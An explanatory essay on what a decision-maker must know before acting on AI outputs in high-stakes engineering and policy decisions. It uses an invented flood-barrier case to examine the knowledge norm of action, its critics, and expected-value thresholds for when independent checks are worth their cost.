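# Epistemic standards for relying on AI outputs in high-stakes engineering and policy decisions

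## What it means to rely on an AI output

Epistemic standards are rules about what a person must know, or what evidence they must have, before they believe a claim or act on it. Criminal courts, drug regulators and the engineering professions have such rules. They are now needed for the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) systems too, because people act on these systems' analyses, designs and forecasts, often without being able to inspect how they were produced. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) names clinical decision support, legal guidance, hiring and policy advice as fields where professionals already do so. The need is greatest in high-stakes decisions, meaning those in which acting on a wrong output would cause serious or irreversible harm.

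Relying on an output means using it as a basis for a decision, whether or not one fully believes it. This includes both an engineer who uses a calculation she finds convincing and a minister who doubts a forecast but uses it because he must decide soon and has nothing better.

### Three outputs for one flood barrier

The following case and its figures are invented. A coastal authority has to decide whether to build a flood barrier across a harbour mouth, and it has three documents from an AI system. The first is a damage analysis, which estimates what a flood would cost the town behind the harbour. The second is a design for the barrier's steel gate. The third is a forecast of storm surge, the rise in sea level caused by a storm's wind and low pressure. It gives a 1 in 200 chance in any one year that the water at the gate will be more than six metres deep.

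An analysis gives its sources and reasoning, so a reader can open the flood reports, see whether the damage figures are there, and follow the steps to the total. This takes longer than it sounds. Magesh and colleagues, whose study Karnatak and colleagues discuss, tested three commercial legal research tools and got fabricated or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of their queries. Some of those answers cited legal sources that did not exist, which a reader can discover quickly by searching. Others cited a real source that did not support the point, and a reader can catch that only by reading the source and judging what it establishes.

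Engineers can check a design with calculations and physical tests before anyone depends on it. An engineer who has no idea how the system came up with the gate can still compute the stresses in it or build a scale model. The forecast is harder to check. Experts can criticise its data and method, but the authority has to decide before the outcome is known, and even a long wait may settle little. Fifty years will pass without such a level about 78% of the time if the true chance is 1 in 200 a year, and about 95% of the time if it is 1 in 1,000, so fifty years without one would do little to distinguish the two.

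The documents also depend on one another. The gate's design load comes from the forecast, and the case for building anything comes from the damage analysis, so an error in either can make the gate the wrong thing to build, even if its own calculations are correct.

### Relying, believing and trusting

Philosophers who write on practical reasoning tend to treat reliance as something a person does with a claim. Schulz (2022), in *Partial Reliance*, follows Timothy Williamson in taking it to be the use of the claim as a premise when reasoning about what to do. A person can believe a claim without relying on it in this sense, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives Michael Bratman's example of someone who believes a ladder is stable but does not accept that it is until they have checked, because so much depends on it. Acceptance here means deciding to stop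 inquiring and act as though the matter were settled. Similarly, the authority's chief engineer may think the gate design is sound but not sign for it until the checks are in. Bas van Fraassen argued that the opposite case is common in science, where researchers accept a theory as an adequate basis for work without thinking it literally true. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, adds that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another.

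According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it involves. Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by how failure affects people. Someone who trusted can be betrayed, but someone who merely relied, for example on an alarm clock that broke, is only disappointed. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies accounts of this sort to AI systems and concludes that they do not appear to be suitable objects of trust between persons, because they have no goodwill towards anyone and no motive to act in anyone's interest. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) finds broad agreement that people rely on artefacts but no such agreement that they trust them. On some accounts, to trust something is just to rely on it because the risk looks low, and in that sense one can presumably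 trust a clock or a chatbot.

It makes sense to trust or distrust the company that made the system, because the company consists of people. But the company's trustworthiness doesn't settle whether its system is good at questions about steel gates. For an authority deciding whether to rely on the system's output, trust in the company is at most one piece of evidence.

Trust and reliance also diverge in practice. Researchers on human use of AI commonly measure trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, a convention that *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) traces to Lee and See. The same paper cites experiments in which a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on a system but not how much they trusted it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who called AI terrible at maths but used it anyway when they were stuck at two in the morning.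 *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) observes that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly, and officials can face the same situation. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* offers the explanation that reliance responds to practical reasons and trust does not. A deadline, for example, is a reason to rely on the surge forecast but not a reason to think it accurate. If officials say in a survey that they distrust AI, that is therefore weak evidence that AI outputs have little influence on their decisions.

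### Four claims about the gate

Suppose the design document ends with the sentence "this gate will withstand the load". A decision-maker might need to know any of four things:

- The gate will hold.
- The system says that the gate will hold, in the sense that its output contains that sentence.
- The gate will probably hold.
- The system is adequate for this kind of question.

The *output claim* is the content of the output taken as a claim about the world. In this case, it is the claim that the gate will hold. If the authority knew that, the question of the gate's strength would be settled.

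Anyone who reads the system's output can see that it contains the sentence, but that has no bearing on the steel unless something ties the system's outputs to the truth. People can easily mistake knowing what an output says for knowing that it is true. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court that Karnatak and colleagues examine, two lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When others questioned the cases, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were. This gave him a second output but no further evidence that the cases existed. The court sanctioned both lawyers and their firm.

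A claim that the gate will *probably* hold allows for failure. Schulz describes this as the difference between full and partial reliance. A person who fully relies on a claim treats it as a fact and does not consider the possibility that it is false, while a person who partially relies on it keeps that possibility in their reasoning. At the harbour, this difference could determine whether anyone draws up an evacuation plan. The claim should also include a probability, because "probably" can describe both a 95% and a 99.99% chance that the gate will hold.

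The last item is an *adequacy claim*, the claim that an output, or the system behind it, is good enough for the use at hand. In this form it concerns a class of questions, such as the strength of steel gates of ordinary shape, and much of the evidence for it comes from the system's performance on other questions in that class. Even an adequate system can get a particular gate wrong, and a hopeless one can get it right by luck. There is disagreement about which of the four a person has to know. One prominent rule is that people should treat only what they know as a reason for acting, which seems to require much more than a good track record.

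### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, and the gate needs both. Verification checks whether a computation or design meets its specification. Validation checks whether a model or result matches the world closely enough for its intended use.

Say the specification requires the gate to withstand still water six metres deep on the seaward side and two metres deep on the harbour side. The net force on each metre of the gate's width is then

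$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho g\,(h_1^2 - h_2^2)$$

where $\rho$ is the density of seawater (about 1,025 kilograms per cubic metre), $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two depths. This comes to about 161,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 16 tonnes. To verify the design, an engineer recomputes that load, works out the stresses it causes in the steel, and compares them with the limit in the specification. She could do all of it without ever having seen the harbour.

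A gate can pass every step of verification and still fail in its first bad winter, so validation requires someone to examine conditions in the harbour. The formula covers still water and leaves out the force of breaking waves. The calculation also assumes the water is six metres deep. The load increases with the square of the depth, so a seventh metre would raise it by about 36%, and a modest error in the surge forecast would produce a proportionally larger error in the load.

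If the AI system that proposes the gate also writes the specification, or fills the gaps in a vague one, then checking the design against the specification is partly checking the system against itself.

### Why general-purpose systems make the question harder

Engineers relied on software long before current AI systems existed. A conventional program that calculates gate stresses solves a fixed set of equations for a known type of input. Its makers can test it on cases with known solutions and publish the range over which it works, and the test results stay valid until someone installs a new version. Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to write replies to almost any request, do not fit this pattern well.

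Generative AI systems have no fixed set of tasks. Karnatak and colleagues contrast the open-ended claims, summaries and explanations these systems produce with the bounded predictions, classifications or recommendations that many earlier decision-support systems gave. Testers cannot list in advance everything that users will ask. In the invented harbour example, one system wrote about property damage, steel and weather, and a good result on one of these topics is weak evidence about the others.

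Performance is also uneven, or "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring each skill by its distance from average human performance. In the paper's example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. The paper offers these figures to illustrate the method, not as a finding about the model. The model's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 0.47 standard deviations above average on the same puzzles, so a weak spot can disappear within one generation, and a user's sense of the weak spots can go out of date just as fast. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that small changes in phrasing, length or format can flip performance, and that users do not at first see where errors are concentrated.

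How confident an answer sounds reveals little about whether it is right. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) compared the wording of models' answers with their accuracy. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used emphatic wording, and two Llama models showed no significant difference. Confidence stated as a percentage is somewhat more informative. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions and found an average stated confidence of 88%, against 79% correct answers. Confidence rose with accuracy, and the models were underconfident on the easiest questions. But when they had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, their average confidence was 34.2% and their actual chance of success was 9.6%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their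 Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between the confidence that models gave to their right and wrong answers. Newer systems may well have improved, since the models that Michael and colleagues tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and those sold as reasoning models were much better calibrated on the age-at-death questions. A user would still need evidence of that improvement for the system and type of question at hand.

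Finally, AI systems change often, and a better average can hide new errors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for questions that an older version answered correctly and its replacement got wrong. One asked for the weekly earnings of a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, where each class has fifteen students paying $15 each. The older model gave the correct answer, $7,425. The newer one gave $2,925, the result of counting the five weekdays as one. On one small programming test, each of five updates failed between 10 and 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the older version had solved. These were small models running without extended reasoning, and the rate for the largest systems may be lower.

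A model's behaviour can change even when its version name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5 in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed when the test was repeated two months later under the same model name. A provider can point such a name at an updated model without telling anyone. Fixing the exact version does not fully solve the problem, since *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found differences between June and August in a model whose version the researchers had pinned. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next, though this was a single case in a small manual trial and could be due to chance variation between runs. Evidence about the system from spring may therefore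 not apply to the system the authority uses in autumn.

### Two questions

Judging the authority's reliance takes more than knowing whether it turned out well. Karnatak and colleagues point out that one user may accept a correct output after examining the evidence and another because the interface nudged them into it, and a record of accepted and rejected outputs would not show the difference. These users differ in their epistemic position, meaning what each knows, has evidence for, or has had someone check at the moment of acting. Two questions follow. What epistemic position must a decision-maker be in before acting on an AI output when an error would have serious consequences? And what can put them in that position?

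In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) describes two ways to evaluate a claim. A person can understand for themselves the grounds on which it counts as true or, failing that, assess how reliable its source is. At the harbour, an engineer who recomputes the stresses does the first, and an official who asks how the system did on earlier gates does the second. Hila holds that only understanding the grounds produces knowledge. If that is right, and if acting well requires knowledge, the official's inquiry could never be enough by itself, however good the system's record.

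## The rule that one should act only on what one knows

Hila's view would rule out the official's inquiry only if acting well requires knowledge. The philosophers Hawthorne and Stanley argue in *Knowledge and Action* (2008) that it does. Standard decision theory, which they oppose on this point, uses confidence instead of knowledge. A rational person weights the value of each possible outcome by her confidence that it will happen, and picks the option with the highest total.

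Hawthorne and Stanley propose instead the *Action-Knowledge Principle*, a version of the knowledge norm of action, which says that a person should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it. Knowledge is therefore necessary, but it can't be sufficient without some restriction, because most of what people know has no bearing on the choice in front of them. To supply that restriction, Hawthorne and Stanley call a choice *p-dependent*, where *p* stands for any claim, when the best option if *p* is true differs from the best option if *p* is false. Suppose the coastal authority can either install the proposed gate or commission a new design. It should install the gate if the gate will withstand the load and commission a new design otherwise, so the choice depends on whether the gate will withstand the load, but not on whether the design document runs to forty pages.

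They use this definition to state the *Reason-Knowledge Principle*: when a choice is p-dependent, it is appropriate to treat *p* as a reason for acting if, and only if, one knows *p*. The principle permits people to treat what they know as a reason, but does not require them to use everything they know.

Both principles concern a person's reasons, and someone can do the right thing for a bad reason. Suppose someone sells a lottery ticket for five dollars when its expected return is two. The sale is sensible, but "this ticket will lose" is a poor reason for it. Likewise, the authority could be right to install the gate because even a doubtful gate is better than leaving the harbour mouth open this winter, but "the gate will hold" would be a poor reason. The authority's reason also affects whether it prepares for the gate to fail.

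### Which claim the engineer must know

The rule requires the engineer to know whichever of the four claims about the gate she uses as her reason. If she signs because the gate will hold, she must know that it will. Her reason can also be that the gate will very probably hold, since Hawthorne and Stanley accept known probabilities as reasons, but then she must know that it very probably will. If she signs because the system is adequate for questions of this kind, she must know that it is, and she would also need to infer something about this particular gate from the system's general adequacy.

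She can know the remaining claim, about what the output contains, just by reading. Knowing this is not enough to let her act on it, because the permission covers only p-dependent choices, where the best option depends on whether p is true. If the system would have endorsed almost any gate, its endorsement makes no difference to which option is best, so her choice doesn't depend on it. If the endorsement does make a difference, that is because the system's outputs on such questions tend to be right. She is then relying on the adequacy claim too, and has to know that as well.

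### The evidence from blame

Much of Hawthorne and Stanley's evidence comes from how people criticise one another. In one example, Hannah and Sarah are looking for a restaurant and will soon lose their reservation. Hannah follows a hunch down the wrong street instead of asking for directions. Sarah can naturally complain that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way, because she didn't know the restaurant was there. In another example, a doctor uses a needle without knowing that it is safe. He seems negligent, and he can't excuse himself by saying that the needle turned out to be safe or that he had felt very confident it was.

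A lottery example shows the difference between knowledge and high probability. Someone has paid a dollar for one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a first prize of $5,000. Before the result is announced, someone else offers them a cent for the ticket. They reason that the ticket will lose, so they will get nothing if they keep it and a cent if they sell it, and therefore they should sell. The first premise is about 99.99% probable and the rest follows, yet the reasoning is absurd, because the chance of the first prize alone makes the ticket worth fifty cents on average. Hawthorne and Stanley argue that the reasoning fails because the owner doesn't know the ticket will lose. An engineer whose only evidence was that 99.99% of comparable gates had held would make the same mistake if she took it as settled that this one would hold and dropped every precaution against its failure.

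Other philosophers doubt that the way people ordinarily criticize actions establishes this rule. In *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, Brown (2008) gives the example of a cook who defends giving Alison the biggest portion of stew by saying that she is training for a marathon. It doesn't follow that only marathon runners may have the biggest portion, or that they should always get it, since someone else at the table might be starving. Similarly, people may cite knowledge to defend an action even if knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting. Brown also notes that people sometimes cite something weaker than knowledge ("the timetable says there's a train") or demand something stronger ("you weren't certain there'd be a bus").

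Littlejohn (2009), in *Must We Act Only on What We Know?*, observes that Hannah's hunch was both baseless and wrong, so a much weaker rule would also forbid acting on it. He answers the lottery argument with a second lottery case. A friend sets off to join Hannah and Sarah at the restaurant where they plan to eat, unaware that Hannah holds a lottery ticket and would celebrate somewhere grander if she won. His belief about where they will be depends on a draw just as the ticket owner's belief does, but nobody would tell him to stop relying on it. Littlejohn concludes that the flaw in the owner's reasoning can't be a lack of knowledge. Hawthorne and Stanley could reply that the owner can see that he lacks knowledge while the friend can't, and that on their account this difference affects whether a person has an excuse.

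### Breaking the rule and having an excuse

Hawthorne and Stanley distinguish breaking the rule from deserving blame for it. A doctor who had every reason to think he knew the needle was safe, and was wrong, has broken the rule but has a good excuse. The usual excuse is that the person couldn't have been expected to realise they were acting on something they didn't know. A doctor who used the needle while aware that he didn't know it was safe can't offer that excuse.

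Hawthorne and Stanley are more lenient about haste. In their view, someone who grabs an umbrella on the way out, with no time to learn whether there is any chance of rain, breaks the rule for an understandable reason. A minister with an hour to decide might offer the same excuse, but he would do better to act on something he knows, for example that the forecast is the best one he can get in an hour.

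An engineer who acts on an unchecked AI output will often be in the position of the doctor without an excuse. Suppose she relies on a general-purpose language model for the gate and checks nothing, despite a warning in the interface that the model makes mistakes. She is well placed to realise that she doesn't know the gate will hold. She would be excused if she had instead used a stress program that her firm had relied on for twenty years, and an unforeseeable fault had corrupted it overnight, because she would have had every reason to think she knew its results were correct. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* could perhaps have said at first that he thought he knew his cases were real, but he could hardly say so once others had questioned them.

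Some philosophers are suspicious of excuses because they also protect the rule from counterexamples. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, critics of the parallel rule for assertion (assert only what you know) object that the appeal to excuses multiplies the senses in which an assertion can be proper, or that it is too general. If a defender can call every reasonable act done without knowledge an excused violation, it is hard to see what could count against the rule.

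### How "knowing is enough" makes knowledge depend on the stakes

The other half of the two-way rule is that knowing something is enough to make it rational to act on it. Fantl and McGrath defend a principle of this kind in *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*: a person knows *p* only if it is rational for them to act as if *p*, which means doing whatever would be rational on the assumption that *p* is true. Assuming the gate will hold, further tests would waste money. So if the engineer knows that it will hold, it is rational for her to skip them.

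That may sound reckless, but there is a careful argument for it. Fantl and McGrath (2014), in *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know*, start from a story by William Clifford about a shipowner who stifles his doubts about an old emigrant ship, convinces himself that she is seaworthy, and collects the insurance when she sinks. Clifford held that the man would have been just as guilty had the ship come home. The argument has four premises, here applied to the gate:

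1. If the engineer knows that the gate will hold, then that claim is well enough supported to be her reason for believing some of the things it suggests, for example that the water behind the gate will stay low.
2. If it is well enough supported to be her reason for some of those beliefs, it is well enough supported to be her reason for any of them, including the belief that more tests would waste money.
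3. If it is well enough supported to be a reason for believing such things, it is well enough supported to be a reason for acting on them, here by skipping the tests.
4. If it is well enough supported to be a reason for skipping the tests, it is well enough supported to justify skipping them.

The last premise is a natural one to dispute. Perhaps the fact that the gate will hold does give the engineer a reason to skip the tests, but the risk of a disaster outweighs it. Fantl and McGrath reply that nobody can sensibly weigh the two against each other. It would be absurd to think, "The gate will hold, and there is a serious risk that it won't, so which matters more?" People do say things like "the ice is thick enough, but I'd better not walk on it, just in case", but Fantl and McGrath take such remarks to express wavering between two views.

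Most philosophers also accept *fallibilism*, the view that people can know things without having the strongest possible justification for them. Combined with the claim that knowledge is enough for acting, it leads to *pragmatic encroachment*, the view that whether a person knows something can depend on what is at stake for them. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A visitor to a nautical museum reads on a placard that an old ship is still seaworthy. This is true, and nothing hangs on it for the visitor. If fallibilism is right, evidence of this quality can be enough for the visitor to know it.
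2. A shipowner has the same evidence about the same ship and believes it just as firmly. He plans to send hundreds of emigrants to sea in her.
3. It would not be rational for him to do so without an inspection, on the word of a placard.
4. If he knew that the ship was seaworthy, it would be rational, because knowledge is enough for acting.
5. So he doesn't know it, although the visitor does.

The two have the same evidence and differ only in what they stand to lose. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny either that the visitor knows, which may mean denying most everyday knowledge too, or that knowledge is enough for acting.

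If an opaque AI system can give anyone knowledge, a student who reads its design document for an essay might know that the harbour gate will hold. The engineer, who has more to lose if the gate fails, could read the same pages, believe them as firmly, and not know it. If that is right, nobody can certify an output as "known" for everyone who will rely on it, because those with more to lose may not know it.

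### Do the stakes change what she knows or what she should do?

Many philosophers find it hard to believe that someone can lose knowledge just because more depends on it. Baron Reed, in *Practical Matters Do Not Affect Whether You Know*, a reply to Fantl and McGrath, argues that raising the stakes changes what a person should do but not what they know. In his example, a waiter says that a cake contains no nuts. Jamie has no allergy and can eat it, but Sasha could die from eating nuts and should have the waiter check with the chef. Reed holds that both know the cake contains no nuts. He thinks knowledge comes in degrees above a minimum, and that Sasha needs a higher degree before she eats. On his account, people hesitate to say that Sasha "knows" because they usually use the word for whatever degree would be useful for the decision.

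In one of Reed's arguments, a psychologist asks a volunteer when Julius Caesar was born. A right answer earns a jelly bean, a wrong answer brings a horrible electric shock, and silence earns nothing. The volunteer remembers that it was 100 BC and tells himself that he knows, but sensibly keeps quiet. Reed then adds a second game, played at the same time with the same question, in which a right answer earns $1,000 and a wrong answer brings a slap on the wrist. The volunteer should answer in the second game and stay silent in the first. Under the Reason-Knowledge Principle, he would then both know and not know when Caesar was born. A coastal authority could easily be in this position if it used one surge forecast both to schedule painting work and to size the gate.

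Reed also objects that pragmatic encroachment reverses the order of deliberation. People want to find out what they know so that they can decide what to do. If knowledge depends on the stakes, they may have to work out what it is rational to do before they can tell whether they know, and then knowing would no longer help them decide.

Fantl and McGrath offer a fallback for anyone who can't accept that knowledge varies with the stakes. That person could drop the first of their four premises, the only one that mentions knowledge, and the other three would still imply, on fallibilist assumptions, that the stakes affect what a person can use as a reason for belief. Reed answers that people stop treating a claim as a reason once they begin to worry that it might be false, even if they still know it. He also notes that small risks add up. If a design rests on fifty independent claims, each 99.9%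 likely to be true, the chance that all fifty are true is only about 95%.

On both readings, the engineer should do more checks before anyone installs the gate. On Fantl and McGrath's view, if she knows the gate will hold, she has checked enough, whereas on Reed's view she can know this and still need to check further. An authority would therefore take a risk by asking only whether she knows, and would learn more by asking what she has checked. Even if Fantl and McGrath are right, she may honestly say "I know it will hold" by an everyday standard that is too low for a flood barrier.

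### Justified beliefs that are true by luck

Brown thinks both halves of the two-way rule are false. To argue that knowledge isn't necessary, she uses a *Gettier case*, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck and so, on most accounts, isn't knowledge. A woman checks a railway website, sees an express at 12.20, and stays in her office until noon because that train will get her to lunch on time. A hacker has replaced the current timetables with last season's. Luckily, the express leaves at 12.20 in both. She doesn't know that there is a 12.20 express, but it seems perfectly appropriate for her to rely on there being one. If her partner later heard about the hacker, he wouldn't tell her that she should have left earlier.

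Littlejohn has a similar case. Audrey repays a ten-dollar debt while passing through a region full of counterfeit notes. She is unaware of the counterfeits, but her own money happens to be genuine. She doesn't know that she has repaid the debt, since she could easily have handed over a fake, but Littlejohn saw nothing wrong with acting on the belief that she had. He proposed that a justified true belief is enough to act on. According to Gao (2016), in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)*, he later gave up this position and now defends a knowledge norm.

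Hawthorne and Stanley reply that the train passenger is blameless because she has an excuse, and that people mistake her blamelessness for good reasoning. Brown answers that the reasoning seems appropriate even when one judges it separately from the person. These intuitions conflict, and it is hard to see what would settle the disagreement.

The same thing could happen with an AI system. Suppose the engineer relies on the system partly because of a published test report, and the provider has since replaced the model but kept its name. By chance, the new model is as good at questions about steel gates. Her belief that the system is adequate is true and, if she had no reason to suspect a switch, justified. On Brown's view her reasoning is fine, while on Hawthorne and Stanley's she has broken the rule but has an excuse. Once she learns that providers make such changes without telling anyone,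 she loses the excuse, and it is doubtful that her belief is still justified. Both sides then agree that she should find out which version she has.

These objections do not justify relying on unchecked outputs. Brown's passenger had consulted the timetable, and Littlejohn's weaker rule still requires a justified, true belief. An engineer who has not examined a gate design and has no evidence about the system that produced it fails that rule too.

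### Knowledge that still calls for a check

Brown uses the example of a surgeon to show that knowing something is not always enough to justify acting on it. The surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney that afternoon. Once the patient is under anaesthetic, she stops to consult the notes. A puzzled student asks a nurse whether the surgeon knows which kidney is diseased. The nurse replies that she does, but that she shouldn't operate without checking because removing the wrong kidney would be so harmful. If the nurse is right, the surgeon knows that the left kidney is diseased but still shouldn't start operating on the basis of that knowledge before she checks.

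Knowing something does not always make it reasonable to bet on it. Liz knows that she was born in England, but it would be foolish of her to accept a bet in which she wins £1 if she was and loses her home if she wasn't.

Defenders of the view that knowledge is enough have three main replies. One is that the high stakes take away both the surgeon's knowledge and Liz's. Brown objects that this reply is circular if that view is meant to help show that stakes affect knowledge. The reply also fails for small bets at terrible odds. Liz shouldn't bet £3 on her place of birth to win a millionth of a millionth of a penny, even though very little is at stake.

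Alternatively, they can say that people are uneasy because the surgeon knows but doesn't know that she knows. Brown finds this implausible because people generally fail to know that they know only in borderline cases, and a diagnosis based on a careful examination and test results doesn't look borderline.

Hawthorne and Stanley also suggest that a surgeon who cut without checking would reason correctly on this occasion but reveal a bad habit, one that will lead to disaster when she only seems to know. Brown objects that if she often only seems to know, it is doubtful that she knows now, and that if this is rare, the habit may not be a vice, since crossing roads that look clear also occasionally ends badly.

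Brown's own view is that the standard varies with the situation. Sometimes less than knowledge is enough, and sometimes a person needs more. This fits the surgeon and the train passenger better than a single rule does, but it gives less guidance, because an engineer who accepts it still has to work out the standard for her gate. The surgeon's case suggests part of the answer. She knows which kidney is diseased but checks anyway, because the check takes a minute and a mistake would be irreversible. An engineer who has recomputed the stresses in the gate and knows that it passes has the same reason to compare her figures with the drawings before anyone cuts the steel.

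Jennifer Lackey's objection concerns the kind of knowledge a person has more than its strength. In her example, a cancer specialist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer without having looked at the test results. A competent colleague reviewed them and told her the diagnosis in passing, without any details. Lackey calls this isolated second-hand knowledge because it rests entirely on another person's word and the specialist knows nothing else relevant. The specialist seems to know the diagnosis, since people learn most things from reliable informants. But it seems wrong for her to present it to the patient as his doctor when she couldn't answer his questions about it.

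A defender of the rule can reply that the engineer lacks something her job requires, and that the rule was never meant to cover the duties of particular jobs. A relative who passed on the same message would do nothing wrong. This is a fair defense of the rule, but it doesn't help the engineer. If she has only the system's verdict that the gate will hold, she has at most isolated second-hand knowledge. She couldn't tell the authority which part of the gate would fail first, or whether the gate would still be safe with a thinner plate. The people who hire a structural engineer expect her to answer such questions, whether philosophers classify that expectation as part of the norm of action or as part of her job.

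### False but close enough

In all of these cases the claim that someone relies on is true, or at least the objection doesn't depend on its being false. Gao describes a scientist who rightly relies on a claim that she believes to be false. Mary has to work out quickly how much fuel a lunar module needs to reach the moon and return. Gao supposes that general relativity is true and that Mary knows it, but using it would take her too long. She instead uses Newton's laws, reasoning from the premise that force equals mass times acceleration, which she believes to be false but a good approximation for her purpose.

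The premise is false, and nobody can know a falsehood, so the Action-Knowledge Principle forbids Mary to use it. Yet her reasoning looks sensible, and engineers and teachers reason the same way. The example also counts against weaker rules such as Littlejohn's, because Mary doesn't believe the premise. She accepts it in roughly Bratman's sense, treating it as true for the task at hand.

The appeal to excuses works badly here because Mary doesn't seem to have done anything that needs an excuse. Yet by Hawthorne and Stanley's account, she should be in the same position as the doctor who knows that he doesn't know his needle is safe, since she knows that she doesn't know Newton's law to be true.

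A better reply is that Mary's real premise is that Newton's law is accurate enough for calculating the fuel, which she does know. Gao grants that Mary could reason from that longer claim and that it helps explain why using the law is reasonable, but denies that Mary has to go through it every time she multiplies a mass by an acceleration. Defenders of the knowledge norm could accept this and extend their rule, so that a person may rely on a claim if they know it or know that relying on it will serve their purpose well. In cases like Mary's, the extended rule still requires her to know that the claim she reasons from will serve her purpose, but the claim itself can be false.

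Gao uses a variant of the case against sufficiency. If Mary had only twenty seconds to enter an estimate, it would be unreasonable for her to start from general relativity, even though she knows it. This variant is less damaging, because the reason not to use the theory is the time it takes. Gao restricts her objection to versions of the rule, such as Hawthorne and Stanley's, on which "appropriate" means rational in a broad sense. Fantl and McGrath claim only that when someone knows something, weak support for it can't be what makes it unreasonable to act on it.

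Gao contrasts Mary with an engineer who uses Newton's laws to design a particle collider. The laws are equally false in both cases, but they are accurate enough for Mary's purpose and not for his, so only he deserves criticism.

The same comparison applies to the gate. Suppose the AI system's design document gives the gate's strength as 250,000 newtons per metre of width, but the true figure is 240,000. The output is false, so the engineer can't know it. But the still-water load in the specification is about 161,000 newtons per metre, so the error doesn't affect whether the gate can withstand it. If breaking waves could raise the load to 245,000, the same error would lead her to approve a gate that fails. In the still-water case, she only needs to know that the stated strength isn't too high by 89,000 newtons per metre or more, the gap between the stated strength and the load. A physical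 test in which the gate carried 170,000 newtons per metre would be good evidence of that, even though she still wouldn't know the gate's actual strength.

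## Acting on probabilities, and when a check is worth its cost

Standard decision theory, the main alternative to the knowledge norm, doesn't require the engineer to know that the gate will hold. She should take the option with the highest *expected value*, meaning the one worth most on average. (Philosophers usually speak of expected utility, since money is a poor measure of some harms.) Schwarz, in *Should one act only upon what one knows?*, argues that sensible people decide this way all the time. For example, Mary is looking for Fred in a park. She sees his friend Ted some way off to the left and turns that way, because the two are often there together. She doesn't know that Fred is to the left, but Schwarz thinks she acts rationally and wouldn't blame her if she were wrong.

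### The threshold for acting

Suppose again that the authority can either install the proposed gate or commission a new design. Count the new design as zero and measure the gate against it. If the gate design is sound, installing it brings a gain *B*. If it is unsound, installing it brings a loss *L*. Where *p* is the probability that the design is sound, the expected value of installing it is

$$pB - (1-p)L$$

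This is positive when $pB > (1-p)L$. Adding $pL$ to both sides gives $p(L+B) > L$, so the authority should install the gate only if

$$p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

Suppose that installing a sound gate would save £2 million compared with commissioning a new design, and installing an unsound one would cost £98 million. The threshold for the probability that the design is sound is then 98/100, or 0.98. If that probability is 0.97, installing the gate would lose £1 million on average (0.97 × 2 − 0.03 × 98 = −1.0). The authority should therefore commission the new design, even though the existing one is very probably sound.

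The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*, here 49 to 1, so a garden sluice that would save £2 and might cause £98 of damage has the same threshold as the flood barrier.

### What a check is worth

The authority can also have someone check the design first. Suppose that an independent analysis costs £0.1 million, catches 90% of unsound designs and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, and that the authority will install the gate only if it passes. The chance that the design is sound and passes is 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215. The chance that it is unsound and passes anyway is 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003. In all other cases the authority commissions a new design, which counts as zero. The expected value of this policy is

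$$0.9215 \times 2 - 0.003 \times 98 - 0.1 \approx 1.45$$

If the design passes, the probability that it is sound rises to 0.9215/(0.9215 + 0.003), or about 0.997, well above the threshold.

Now suppose the analysis catches only 30% of unsound designs. The chance that a design is unsound and still passes is then 0.03 × 0.70 = 0.021, and the other figures stay the same.

| Policy | Expected value (£ million) | Probability that an installed gate is sound |
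|---|---|---|
| Commission a new design | 0 | n/a |
| Install without a check | −1.00 | 0.970 |
| Install after passing a check that catches 90% of faults | 1.45 | 0.997 |
| Install after passing a check that catches 30% of faults | −0.32 | 0.978 |

Even if the design passes the weaker check, the probability is still just under 0.98, so the authority should commission a new design whatever the result. It should skip that check and save the £0.1 million, because a check is worth paying for only if one of its results would change the decision. With the other figures unchanged, this check would have to catch about 41% of unsound designs to be worth its price. An official who hears only that the design passed an independent check can't tell whether the check was good enough.

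A check can also be worthwhile when the probability that the design is sound is already above the threshold. At 0.99, installing the gate unchecked is worth £1.0 million, but using the better check first is worth about £1.68 million. That check is worth its cost at any probability between about 0.85 and 0.998. Brown's surgeon, who knows which kidney is diseased but looks at the notes anyway, is in a similar position.

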